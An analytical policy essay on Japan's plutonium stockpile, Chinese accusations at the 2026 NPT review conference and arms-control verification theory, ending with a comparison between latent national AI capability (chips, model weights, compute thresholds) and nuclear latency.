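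Katahara warned in 1997 that regional proliferation would become inevitable if the Koreas, Taiwan and China followed Japan's example. This prediction now looks too strong. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan has built a reprocessing or enrichment plant, North Korea pursued plutonium for weapons without needing a Japanese model, and China was free to reprocess as a nuclear-armed state. But if South Korea does build such plants, Japan's status will have helped it to get permission. Japan's good behaviour makes permission more likely, because South Korea can promise the same inspections and ask why Washington should accept them in one country but not the other.

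### South-East Asia

The evidence from South-East Asia is slight, and most of it is not about weapons. The coastal governments that worried about the *Akatsuki Maru* feared what an accident might do to busy straits. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys officials, academics and business people across the region each year, and they trusted Japan more than any other major power in every edition from 2019 to 2025. The survey question is about trust in general and does not mention plutonium, so some respondents may never have thought about Japan's stock. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a widespread fear that Japan is about to build a bomb.

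### China's case in 2026

On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a situation in which Japanese law could allow its forces to fight alongside the United States. In response, China warned its citizens against travelling to Japan and stopped imports of Japanese seafood. It soon added nuclear weapons to its complaints. Takaichi strengthened that complaint by refusing to say that the three non-nuclear principles would stay unchanged, as did the official in her office who said Japan should have nuclear weapons.

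Two Chinese think tanks, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the China Institute of Nuclear Industry Strategy, published a report called *Nuclear Ambitions of Japan's Right-Wing Forces* on 8 January 2026. Its ten recommendations included stronger IAEA checks on Japan and a discussion at that spring's NPT review conference, according to *Report issues red alert over Japanese nuclear ambitions* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The association's secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng, said the recent Japanese statements were not "isolated incidents or personal views".

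The Chinese Foreign Ministry took up the same points in its *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), written for the conference and posted on its website on 30 April. The ministry argued that Japan had long wanted nuclear weapons, that it was stockpiling plutonium "far beyond civilian needs", and that it was "only inches away from crossing the nuclear threshold". It also argued that the Allied declarations at the end of the Second World War forbid Japan any industry that would let it rearm, a ban that, read literally, would rule out much of Japan's modern economy.

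The ministry supports its claim about plutonium with a footnote whose numbers all come from the Cabinet Office's report for 2024. The footnote gives the total of 44.4 tonnes, the split between Japan, Britain and France, and the 191 tonnes still inside spent fuel. These figures are correct, but they weaken the ministry's claim because they show that four-fifths of the separated plutonium was outside Japan. Japan could not have written a similar footnote about China, which has published no figure for its civilian plutonium for years.

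Other claims are less accurate. The ministry says that Japan owns an operational reprocessing plant and "consistently manufactures" plutonium, but the Tokai plant has closed, the Rokkasho plant is unfinished and Japan separated no plutonium in 2025. As evidence of intent, the ministry cites a 2013 book in which Toshio Tamogami, a former air force chief, set out a plan for Japan to build its own nuclear weapons within twenty years. The government had dismissed Tamogami in 2008 over an essay defending Japan's wartime conduct, so his book is weak evidence of official policy.

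The ministry's demands vary a good deal in how much they would reduce the danger it describes.

| China's demand | Likely effect on the danger of a Japanese bomb |
|---|---|
| The conference should treat Japan's "dangerous inclination" as an important issue | No direct effect, though it would embarrass Japan |
| Japan should reaffirm the NPT and the three principles, admit no nuclear weapons and develop no nuclear submarines | Some reassurance, but most of it concerns American weapons and Japan's navy |
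| Japan should correct the imbalance between its supply and use of nuclear material, with a timetable | A real reduction, if Japan kept to the timetable |
| The IAEA should inspect Japan more often and more intensively, taking account of what states say and do | Earlier warning of diversion, but no change in the stock |
| Other states should be cautious about nuclear energy cooperation with Japan | Possibly harmful, because Japan relies on France to turn plutonium into MOX fuel |
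| Japan should accept strict long-term monitoring of the water it releases from Fukushima | None |

The timetable is the best of these demands, and the case for it does not depend on China's view of Japanese motives, since the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's working group also wanted Japan to work off its excess. The demand for more inspection is weaker, because Japan is already the most inspected country in the world. China also wants the agency to adjust its checks according to what politicians say. This would make sense if such statements reliably indicated a weapons programme, but it would also encourage every government to demand more inspections of its rivals whenever one of their politicians said something alarming.

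Much of this complaint looks tactical. The campaign followed a quarrel about Taiwan that the ministry's paper does not mention, and the paper's section on Fukushima water has nothing to do with weapons. China has nuclear weapons of its own, and by the mid-1990s it was planning reprocessing plants and fast reactors for reasons that Skolnikoff and colleagues found strikingly similar to Japan's.

But there is evidence that China's concern is real. China was complaining about the plutonium long before Takaichi took office, and in 2014 it was right to demand an explanation for the 640 kg missing from Japan's declarations. Japanese politics has also changed. In 1999 a vice-minister for defence, Shingo Nishimura, had to resign promptly after suggesting that Japan should consider nuclear weapons. After the official's remark in December 2025, the government spokesman would not say whether the official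 would keep the job. A Chinese analyst could reasonably notice the difference without believing that Japan was close to building a bomb.

### Japan's reply and the silence of others

Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, promised in New York on 29 April to "resolutely prevent Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons", according to Jiji Press' *China Vows to Block Japan's N-Arms Possession at NPT Meeting*. Another Chinese delegate said Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons was now a reality. Tomiko Ichikawa, Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, answered that the three principles did not permit the introduction of nuclear weapons and that Japan used nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes.

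China repeated the charge on 4 May in the committee on non-proliferation, this time stressing the gap between how much nuclear material Japan could produce and how much it used. Japan called the argument groundless and said it firmly maintained the principles, according to Jiji Press' *China Raps Japan Again at NPT Review Conference* (2026).

Ichikawa described Japan's policy correctly, but by November the government was reportedly planning the emergency exception. China was therefore right that Japan might relax its ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country, though this did not support China's larger claim that Japan was pursuing its own bomb. Because the reply relied on the principles, any later change to them would make it look evasive.

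Jiji Press quoted no third government on either side of the dispute. Other delegations may have stayed silent because they trusted Japan, wanted to stay out of a quarrel between two important trading partners, or had more urgent business. On 4 May participants in another committee were urging Iran to resume cooperation with the IAEA. They could object to a specific refusal by Iran, whereas Japan was admitting inspectors and publishing its stock.

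Japan's replies, as Jiji Press reported them, addressed the plutonium's purpose but not the amount. Inspectors' findings support Japan's position that it has not diverted plutonium, and the Chinese delegates offered no evidence that any material was missing. But they had asked when the stock would match Japan's needs, and Japan gave no date.

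## How much of the calm came from transparency, and how much from other causes?

Transparency probably accounts for the smaller part of the calm about Japan. It gives good reason to believe that Japan has not diverted any plutonium. But American protection and Japanese politics explain Japan's restraint better, and China's alarm grew in 2025 and 2026 while the inspectors' findings stayed the same. Nobody can work out the exact shares, partly because a protected country with a free press can easily admit inspectors.

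Japan's restraint and other countries' tolerance of its plutonium may have different causes. Inspection could encourage restraint only by making a secret programme likely to fail, but it could affect tolerance more directly by showing other governments that no plutonium was missing.

### Why Japan has not built a bomb

The simplest explanation for the calm is American protection. *Dynamic institutionalization*, a 2019 article on the origins of Japan's nuclear policy, argues that Japan forgoes nuclear weapons because it judges the American nuclear umbrella to be its best protection, as long as the American promise stays credible. The article attributes reprocessing to domestic politics and the lack of a permanent solution for spent fuel, and concludes that Japan is not deliberately keeping open the option to build weapons.

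Other countries' histories support the first half of this argument. Levite and Dalton note that the United States gave guarantees to several states that had explored nuclear weapons, and that Germany and Italy, which had gone furthest among its NATO allies, were included in the alliance's nuclear sharing. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea if the country's leaders continued their weapons effort. This makes inspection more important, because a Japanese government caught by inspectors diverting plutonium would risk losing American protection.

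The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2011) offers an explanation that could hold even if a prime minister wanted the bomb. He borrows the idea of "veto players", actors who must all agree before a policy can change radically. Policy becomes more rigid as their number grows. Most countries, including democracies, modelled their early nuclear institutions on the wartime Manhattan Project, with a secretive commission that answered to the top leader. India's 1948 law followed this model. In a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, Hymans writes that it let a newly elected prime minister decide in 1998, secretly and alone, to bring nuclear weapons into the arsenal.

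According to Hymans, the number of veto players in Japan has grown since the 1950s. They include the economy ministry, which controlled licensing when he wrote. He concludes that Japan could hardly make a radical change quickly or quietly, so foreign governments would have time to intervene. The same rigidity would make it hard for Japan to give up plutonium, and what looks like hedging may be only the result of old choices that nobody can reverse. Events since 2011 fit this fairly well. Japan abandoned the Monju reactor, but it kept building Rokkasho through the Fukushima accident and 27 postponements.

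India is an imperfect comparison. Levite and Dalton date its decision to start making weapons to the late 1980s or early 1990s, so its prime minister in 1998 had a much smaller step to take than a Japanese prime minister would. Japan can also lose veto players, as it did when Komeito left the government in 2025. Hymans's argument is stronger for building a bomb than for changing the non-nuclear principles, because the cabinet can change the principles by itself, while a weapons programme would need the cooperation of many more people.

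Practical obstacles and public opinion also help explain the calm. The Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Nuclear Future* said Japan appeared to lack expertise in bomb design, reliable delivery vehicles, sites for nuclear tests and an intelligence programme able to protect and conceal the work. Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan will not go nuclear (yet)*, found negligible support in Japan for an independent deterrent. But he thought Japanese leaders had made sure the law would not seriously constrain them, and that the door to a Japanese bomb "remains ajar". Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, describe how people have treated Japan's "nuclear allergy" as if it were genetic and predicted that Japan could almost never reverse course. Public opinion can change faster than that, and the lack of a test site would not stop a government content with a simple design.

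### Latency as a lever

Albessard (2022), in *Japan's Nuclear Latency*, a study published by the French defence ministry's research institute, argues that Japan benefits from other countries' worry. In this view, Tokyo cultivates its latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly, and uses it for diplomatic leverage. The possibility of a Japanese bomb is supposed to make China and North Korea more careful about upsetting the status quo. It is also supposed to push Washington to strengthen its guarantees, because a Japan that felt abandoned might build one.

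If Albessard is right, publishing the plutonium balance helps Tokyo partly by reminding Beijing and Washington how much material Japan has. Levite and Dalton describe a similar logic in states at the nuclear threshold, and add that the threat works only if the state also credibly promises to hold back as long as others do. To keep this leverage, a state therefore has to reassure others somewhat, but not so much that they stop worrying.

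Albessard's evidence includes statements by senior politicians, such as Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi's remark about nuclear weapons in 2002 that it was significant that "although we could have them, we don't". Such remarks show that politicians see a use for latency, but not that officials kept the plutonium programme going for that reason. The stock in Britain suggests that they did not. Those 21.7 tonnes would be almost useless in a crisis, so a government that wanted plutonium only for leverage could have accepted Britain's offer to take them over and lost very little. Keeping them is easier to explain by power companies' reluctance to write off what they had paid for.

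Both accounts could be partly true, since a programme that began and survived for domestic reasons can still be useful to diplomats. The programme would then have started as latency but been used as a mild form of hedging.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

During its dispute with Japan, China went from occasional complaints to asking an NPT conference to act. Yet Japan's total plutonium stock was 44.4 tonnes at the end of both 2024 and 2025, and the IAEA drew its broader conclusion for Japan as usual. This is only a rough test, but it suggests that other countries' alarm doesn't depend mainly on the plutonium and how well inspectors can follow it.

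What had changed was mostly political. The quarrel over Taiwan had begun, and the Japanese government had become less firm about the non-nuclear principles.

The test is imperfect because two other developments could also have worried Chinese officials. The plutonium inside Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes in November 2025, the month of the quarrel, and Rokkasho's official opening date was approaching. But shipments of MOX fuel from France had also reached Japan in 2021 and 2022 without a comparable campaign, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's paper relied on figures for the end of 2024, before the latest shipment arrived.

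Japan's transparency did not change, so it cannot explain why alarm grew, but it may explain why alarm did not grow further or spread. In 2014 China could point to a gap of 640 kg of plutonium in Japan's accounts, but in 2026 it had no such gap to point to. Good accounts seem to remove one reason for suspicion but do little about the others.

### Five states compared

Another way to separate the causes is to compare Japan with states that have some of the same features.

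| State | Latency | Openness | Protection | Treatment by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium | Additional Protocol since 1999, detailed public balance | American treaty and umbrella | American consent to reprocessing, Chinese protests |
| Germany | Enrichment plant; gave up reprocessing | Additional Protocol and Euratom inspectors | NATO, with a part in nuclear sharing | Little suspicion today |
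| South Korea | Large reactor industry, no enrichment or reprocessing plant | Additional Protocol since 2004, after undeclared experiments | American treaty and umbrella | Decades of American refusal of general consent |
| Brazil | Enrichment plant, naval reactor programme | No Additional Protocol; mutual inspection with Argentina | No nuclear umbrella | Disputes over access, no sanctions |
| Iran | Enrichment to 60 per cent by 2025 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 | No nuclear umbrella | Sanctions, then attacks in 2025 and 2026 |

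The United States protects both Japan and South Korea, and both now accept the same inspections, but of the two only Japan has general US consent to reprocess spent fuel. South Korea's past weapons effort probably explains part of the difference. Japan also had a reprocessing plant ready to run in 1977, and the United States found it harder to stop a finished plant than to refuse permission for a new one.

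Brazil shows that other countries can tolerate a state's nuclear programme without an Additional Protocol. Its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s, and Argentina had a secret enrichment plant. Their presidents visited each other's plants in 1987 and 1988, and in 1991 the two governments created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to check the other. Brazil has been less open with the IAEA. In 2004 it kept its centrifuges behind panels, citing commercial secrets, until the two sides reached a compromise.

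Argentina could directly inspect the Brazilian nuclear activities that worried it, and Japan has never offered South Korea or China similar access. But relations between Argentina and Brazil had already improved when both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, so the inspections may have confirmed trust that political change had created. Brazil also has no enemy that fears a Brazilian bomb, and it enriches uranium only to the low levels that power reactors need.

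West Germany offers the most direct evidence that inspection can calm an opponent. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, cite American records from 1967, when the West German government was deciding whether to join the NPT. German officials feared that Soviet citizens working as inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also expected inspection to give Moscow less reason to attack, because it could check that they were not secretly building a bomb. The records don't establish how far inspection actually reassured Moscow. Germany has also since stopped reprocessing and closed its power reactors, so there is less to worry about.

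### What happened to Iran

Iran shows how much a state loses when inspectors lose access. In a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted tight limits on its enrichment and let inspectors see far more than before. Although the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, objecting among other things that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran then enriched well beyond the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

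Iranian officials also talked about their nuclear capabilities. In 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the country's atomic energy organisation, compared Iran to someone who had made a car's engine and gearbox. Levite and Dalton quote him as evidence that Iran wanted others to know it had the parts of a weapon. Transparency about the uranium did not help, because what inspectors confirmed was alarming. Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

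In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which Iran had declared and inspectors had visited. In 1981, Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. Being open to inspection did not protect either country from a government that had decided to attack.

Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it still could not verify the highly enriched uranium. The bombing had damaged the plants but left other governments knowing less about the material that worried them most. Iran could also no longer point to inspectors' findings when its enemies accused it of hiding the uranium. Israel and the United States began broader attacks in February 2026. Iran's lack of openness does not by itself explain them, because Iran had been attacked while inspectors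 were still working there.

Levite and Dalton think that Iran's leaders may reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them vulnerable, especially when they look at North Korea. Other governments may also draw a lesson about inspection, but Japan can ignore it more easily than Iran can, because an attack on Rokkasho would mean war with the United States.

### Why five cases cannot settle it

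The four possible explanations are protection, domestic politics, cost and openness. If each were simply present or absent, there would be sixteen combinations, and five states can cover at most five of them. The causes also tend to occur together. American allies are mostly open societies, which find inspection less of a burden, so it is hard to separate the causes' effects by comparing states.

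States also choose how open to be, and a government with nothing to hide is more likely to admit inspectors. Its good reputation may therefore come from its good behaviour, which inspection only made visible. The United States protects three of these five states and is also one of the main judges of all five, so its tolerance is not an independent measure of how dangerous they look.

The most useful case for separating the effect of transparency from that of alliance would be a state with Japan's plutonium and openness but no powerful ally. Iran between 2016 and 2018 comes closest. It had exceptional inspections and no such ally, and the United States still withdrew from the nuclear deal. But Iran also differed from Japan in other ways: it had a history of weapons work and a bad relationship with Washington, and it had given up most of its enriched uranium.

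### When inspection itself is dangerous

The attacks on Iran raise a question Japan seldom has to ask, which is whether an inspector's knowledge could help an enemy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem mathematically. One state might secretly arm, and another wants to be sure that it does not. They can make a deal in which the second state rewards the first for not arming. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect.

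For the deal to hold, cheating must not pay. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects it, S is the reward the cheater loses if the deal collapses, G is the advantage a new weapon would bring, and k is the cost of trying. The bracket on the left is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because monitoring detects it or because the effort succeeds and the weapon becomes known.

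If S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 4, and monitoring must catch at least one attempt in three. If the state is more skilled and λ is 15 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 59 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this the "transparency requirement", and it is high for a country as proficient as Japan.

A deal must also meet a "security requirement". Inspectors may see things unrelated to the banned weapon, such as where the air defences are or how the leader is guarded. If openness reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state refuses to open up that far. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum openness needed for verification is below the maximum that is safe. If openness carried no military risk, the model predicts that the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting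 it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors wanted to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing weapons and for protecting him. The United States took his refusals as evidence of guilt and invaded in 2003.

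Better-designed inspections can sometimes widen the gap between the two limits. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them at home. They settled for inspections that included a single production plant, where a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others.

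The theory's weak point is that it relies on what officials believed at the time to judge how dangerous inspection was. Soviet leaders became more willing to admit inspectors partly because they had decided that their generals were hiding incompetence rather than vital secrets. But they may have come to believe this partly because they wanted a deal. The Iraqi case is more convincing because recordings of Saddam's private meetings show his fear.

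Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection reveals few secrets in a state where the press is free and civilian firms run the plants that inspectors visit. Japan is almost exactly such a state. American protection probably also made openness safer, since Japan had less reason to fear that China would use what it learned to plan an attack. This is another reason why nobody can divide the credit neatly between openness and the alliance. The 2015 deal with Iran also fits the theory. It allowed extensive checks at civilian plants but no routine monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

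### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe, one of whom also worked on the earlier model, use two measures to ask why some technologies are easier to verify than others. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a military one. "Integration" is how widely armies and companies use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector who looks at one thing will learn about many others.

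Hard-to-distinguish technology needs closer inspection, while widely integrated technology makes close inspection more dangerous. The two measures produce four situations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Inspection risky but seldom needed: warships |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Close inspection needed and fairly safe: nuclear technology | Close inspection needed but too risky: cyber weapons, drones |

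Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Long-range rockets are an example of a technology that moved between groups. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on freezing missile numbers, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets stood on well-known pads, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. In 1978 and 1979 the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or damage it. Neither side could prove that its spacecraft were harmless without revealing too much, and the talks failed.

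It is hard to reassure people about nuclear technology because civilian and military programmes share many of the same early steps. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the early stages of a weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". A Chinese analyst can therefore learn very little from a satellite photograph of Rokkasho, and someone has to go inside and measure. But nuclear plants are few, and usually separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Japan can let inspectors measure the plutonium at Rokkasho while revealing almost nothing about, for example, its warships.

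The four categories are coarse, since the researchers coded each technology themselves and most arms agreements also depended on politics. They also cover only agreements not to build a weapon, which do not limit latency, the ability to build one quickly. In 1968 the US State Department observed that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be closest to a bomb, and inspection does not reduce that ability.

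## How does latent national AI capability differ from a plutonium stockpile?

Latent national AI capability is the ability of a state that has not produced or deployed frontier-level AI to do so quickly if it decided to. The chips that AI runs on resemble a plutonium stockpile in that they are physical objects inspectors could count. The rest of the capability is knowledge and software. Someone can copy a trained model in a few hours without removing the original, and better methods let the same chips achieve more each year. A yearly account like Japan's plutonium balance would therefore miss much of what might worry other governments.

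### The parts of the capability

Developers train a large model by feeding it huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The weights are the finished product, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A state that wanted frontier-level AI would need:

- chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres that link thousands of them together;
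- electric power, which can exceed 100 megawatts for a single site;
- engineers who know how to train large models;
- training methods and data;
- the weights of a capable model, its own or somebody else's.

A state with chips, power, engineers, methods and data can produce its own model weights. A state that already has weights mainly needs chips and power to use them, even if nobody in the country could have trained the model.

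The comparison with nuclear latency is weak in one respect, because no treaty forbids states from building frontier AI, and South Korea openly intends to try. Japan has promised not to build nuclear weapons, so outsiders can ask how close it is to breaking that promise. With frontier AI, other governments have to worry about what a state might do with the system, and they have no agreed limit to judge it by.

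### Three programmes in late 2026

Japan's industry ministry is funding FRONTia, a project to develop models for robots and factories. The project could receive up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, including 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 (Chen 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). Later payments depend on annual reviews. The developer, Noetra, has 44 investors, led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. It plans to start building a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs in April 2027 and open it in June 2028. Until then, it will use other Japanese providers' computers. The site will have 140 megawatts of capacity (NVIDIA 2026). The project is supposed to produce a model with roughly a trillion weights by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*.

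South Korea is aiming more directly at the frontier. On 2 December its parliament passed a 2027 budget that gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). Half of this, 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), is for a new project to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. Under the plan described in The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), the government would invest as a shareholder, spending 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won on training data, and companies would have to match the investment. The government has also bought 13,000 GPUs for 1.46 trillion won and spread them across three cloud companies, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026).

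A chip count alone is not very informative. The new Korean GPUs would cost about $290,000 each, while TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* cites rack prices for Japan's project that work out to $70,000 to $97,000 per GPU. Memory, networking, buildings and running costs may explain the difference, but a suspicious neighbouring country could not tell from the published total.

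Britain has put most of its public AI money into shared computers for researchers and small firms. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,280 GPUs in a 5-megawatt facility and can perform over 21 exaFLOP/s, or 21 billion billion low-precision calculations a second, according to Computer Weekly. It is part of the AI Research Resource, which the government has promised over £1 billion to expand at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the technology department (DSIT, 2026). The UK government puts the target at 420 exaFLOP. The autumn 2026 Budget added £140 million for "Sovereign AI" and related work, which the industry association techUK called "modest by global AI investment standards" in its *Budget Bytes*.

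### Who might feel threatened, and by what

China's 2026 campaign against Japan was about nuclear weapons, so nobody can yet say with much confidence how much these AI programmes alarm other governments, though it is easier to identify what those governments probably fear.

Military use is the most obvious concern. When South Korean President Lee Jae-myung presented the 2027 budget, he announced funding for the frontier model and promised an army that combines soldiers with AI, robots and drones, according to DonanımHaber's *Güney Kore, en güçlü yapay zeka için düğmeye bastı*. The science ministry says the frontier project will address national security needs. Officials in North Korea or China could reasonably suspect that the army will end up using the model.

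Cyber attack is harder to separate from ordinary security work. The Korean ministry also plans models that detect hacking and defend against it automatically, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. A model that can find weaknesses in a country's own networks could also find them in other countries' networks.

A sudden jump in capability can alarm even a friendly government. South Korea's vice-minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, said officials and companies agreed that competition had entered a completely different phase since April, when the American company Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The two finalists in an existing national competition are still due to receive 1,000 GPUs each, but the government has added a frontier project with 10,000. If an American model could change an ally's plans this much, a similar leap in Seoul or Tokyo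 might change a rival's plans at least as much.

The last fear is that developers lose control of a powerful system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists this among the global risks that could lead even rival powers to cooperate, along with AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. Evidence of good intentions does not address this fear, because an American official could trust Japan completely and still worry about an accident in a Japanese data centre.

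### Plutonium, chips and weights compared

| | Separated plutonium | Chips and data centres | Weights and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes when sealed in containers, less exactly in a running plant | Yes, if they have access | They can list models, but not every copy |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No, and making more takes advanced factories | Yes, at almost no cost |
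| Can it move unseen? | With difficulty, past seals and detectors | Smugglers can move chips, but a large site stays put | Yes, over a network or on a small drive |
| Does civilian use look different? | Hardly, until a state makes metal from it | No, the same chips serve both | Often not, until someone uses the model |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, reactors burn part of it and make the rest hard to handle | No | No |
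| Who supplies it? | A few reprocessing plants | Mostly Nvidia | Developers in several countries |
| How long does a change of course take? | Weeks to make metal, plus work on a warhead | About two years for a new site, very little to reassign an old one | Months to train a large model, less to adapt one |

Chips are the part of latent AI capability most like plutonium, and in one way they are easier to track, because inspectors could count them as separate items, as they count fuel assemblies, without having to measure liquid in pipes. But Japan can promise to shrink its plutonium stock by burning it as MOX fuel, whereas training a model does not use up the chips. Engineers who have trained a model for factory robots can then use the same chips to train a military one. Vaynman and Volpe describe this difficulty for technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military uses are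 hard to tell apart.

### A copy leaves the accounts in balance

Nuclear accounting works because removing 8 kg of plutonium from a plant leaves it with 8 kg less. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checked the records would find every declared file there, even if someone had taken copies elsewhere.

Model weights are easy to copy. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Security staff can make copying much harder, but once a copy is outside, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy made from it.

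Some of the most convincing measures for plutonium would be much less convincing for model weights. When Japan shipped 331 kg of research plutonium to the United States, it no longer had that plutonium. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's working group wanted Japan to place its excess stock in the IAEA's custody, which would also put the material out of Japan's reach. But a government that handed over or deleted a model could keep a copy, and would struggle to prove that it had not.

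The danger from stolen model weights depends on who receives them. Serving a large model to many users takes a lot of hardware, so the weights are of limited use to a group with few chips. They are much more useful to a state that has already built data centres, and national AI programmes are creating such states.

### Thresholds that go out of date

The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg has lasted for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change. AI regulators have looked for a similar number in compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most strictly regulated class if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Isambard-AI could reach that figure in about two and a half weeks if it sustained a third of its peak speed. The 420 exaFLOP of computing capacity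 that Britain plans could reach it in less than a day.

Computers are getting faster, and researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. An older OpenAI estimate, for image recognition, was sixteen months. Over three years, a halving time of sixteen months would cut the compute needed to about a fifth, eight months to less than a twentieth, and five months to less than a hundredth. At the eight-month rate, a developer in 2027 could stay just under the European threshold and match a model that would have needed more than twenty times as much compute in 2024.

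These rough estimates come from particular tests, mostly of older models, and may not hold for the abilities that governments fear most. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still name algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. They also expect that governments may eventually have to monitor what developers do with a model after its main training run, which a limit on that run would not cover.

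The same progress affects what a published stock of chips can do. Suppose Japan's new data centre opens in 2028 with 27,500 GPUs and still has 27,500 in 2030. On the middle estimate, reaching a given performance would by then take an eighth of the compute, so the same chips could do it eight times as fast. A yearly chip balance would show no change. Rivals would gain from better methods too, so Japan's relative position might not improve. But a government worried about one specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, would care about the absolute level.

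Regulators can revise an AI threshold every year or tie it to tests of what a model can do. Either approach requires continual judgment and agreement, whereas IAEA inspectors can use the same 8 kg figure for plutonium every year.

### Starting from somebody else's model

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Estimates of how far these "open-weight" models trail the best closed ones vary with the measure. Epoch AI found gaps of five to twenty-two months in 2024, and an average gap of about three months in a different comparison a year later. A state with enough chips can therefore start with a model that was recently close to the frontier and focus on adapting it.

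Adapting a model usually takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors can ignore smaller ones. This is sensible, but a ministry that fine-tuned a downloaded model on military data might never reach that scale.

Open-weight models raise a state's latent AI capability without any decision by its government. A state with many AI chips comes closer to the frontier whenever a company anywhere publishes the weights of a better model. Japan's plutonium stock, by contrast, grows only if a plant separates more or an owner is allocated more, and the yearly balance records both.

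The head start from open models is less alarming because every country can have it. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models, so Beijing could hardly complain if Seoul started from one. Foreign analysts can also download and test the same model, which gives them a rough minimum for what the ally can do, but they cannot see what the ally has added with its own data. South Korea is willing to spend trillions of won to match models it could download, which suggests that it also wants the skills and control over later versions, since a foreign company may stop publishing.

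### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart answer much of this pessimism by focusing on hardware. They recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than hoping to find secret data centres, because the chain is narrow and chips are close to the activity that governments want to control. Nvidia had 92 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to an IoT Analytics figure in The Korea Herald's *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea's AI ambitions*. Large sites also need land, cooling and a big electricity supply, which are hard to hide. A state that has a dangerous model, or engineers who can train one, still needs chips to run it on a large scale.

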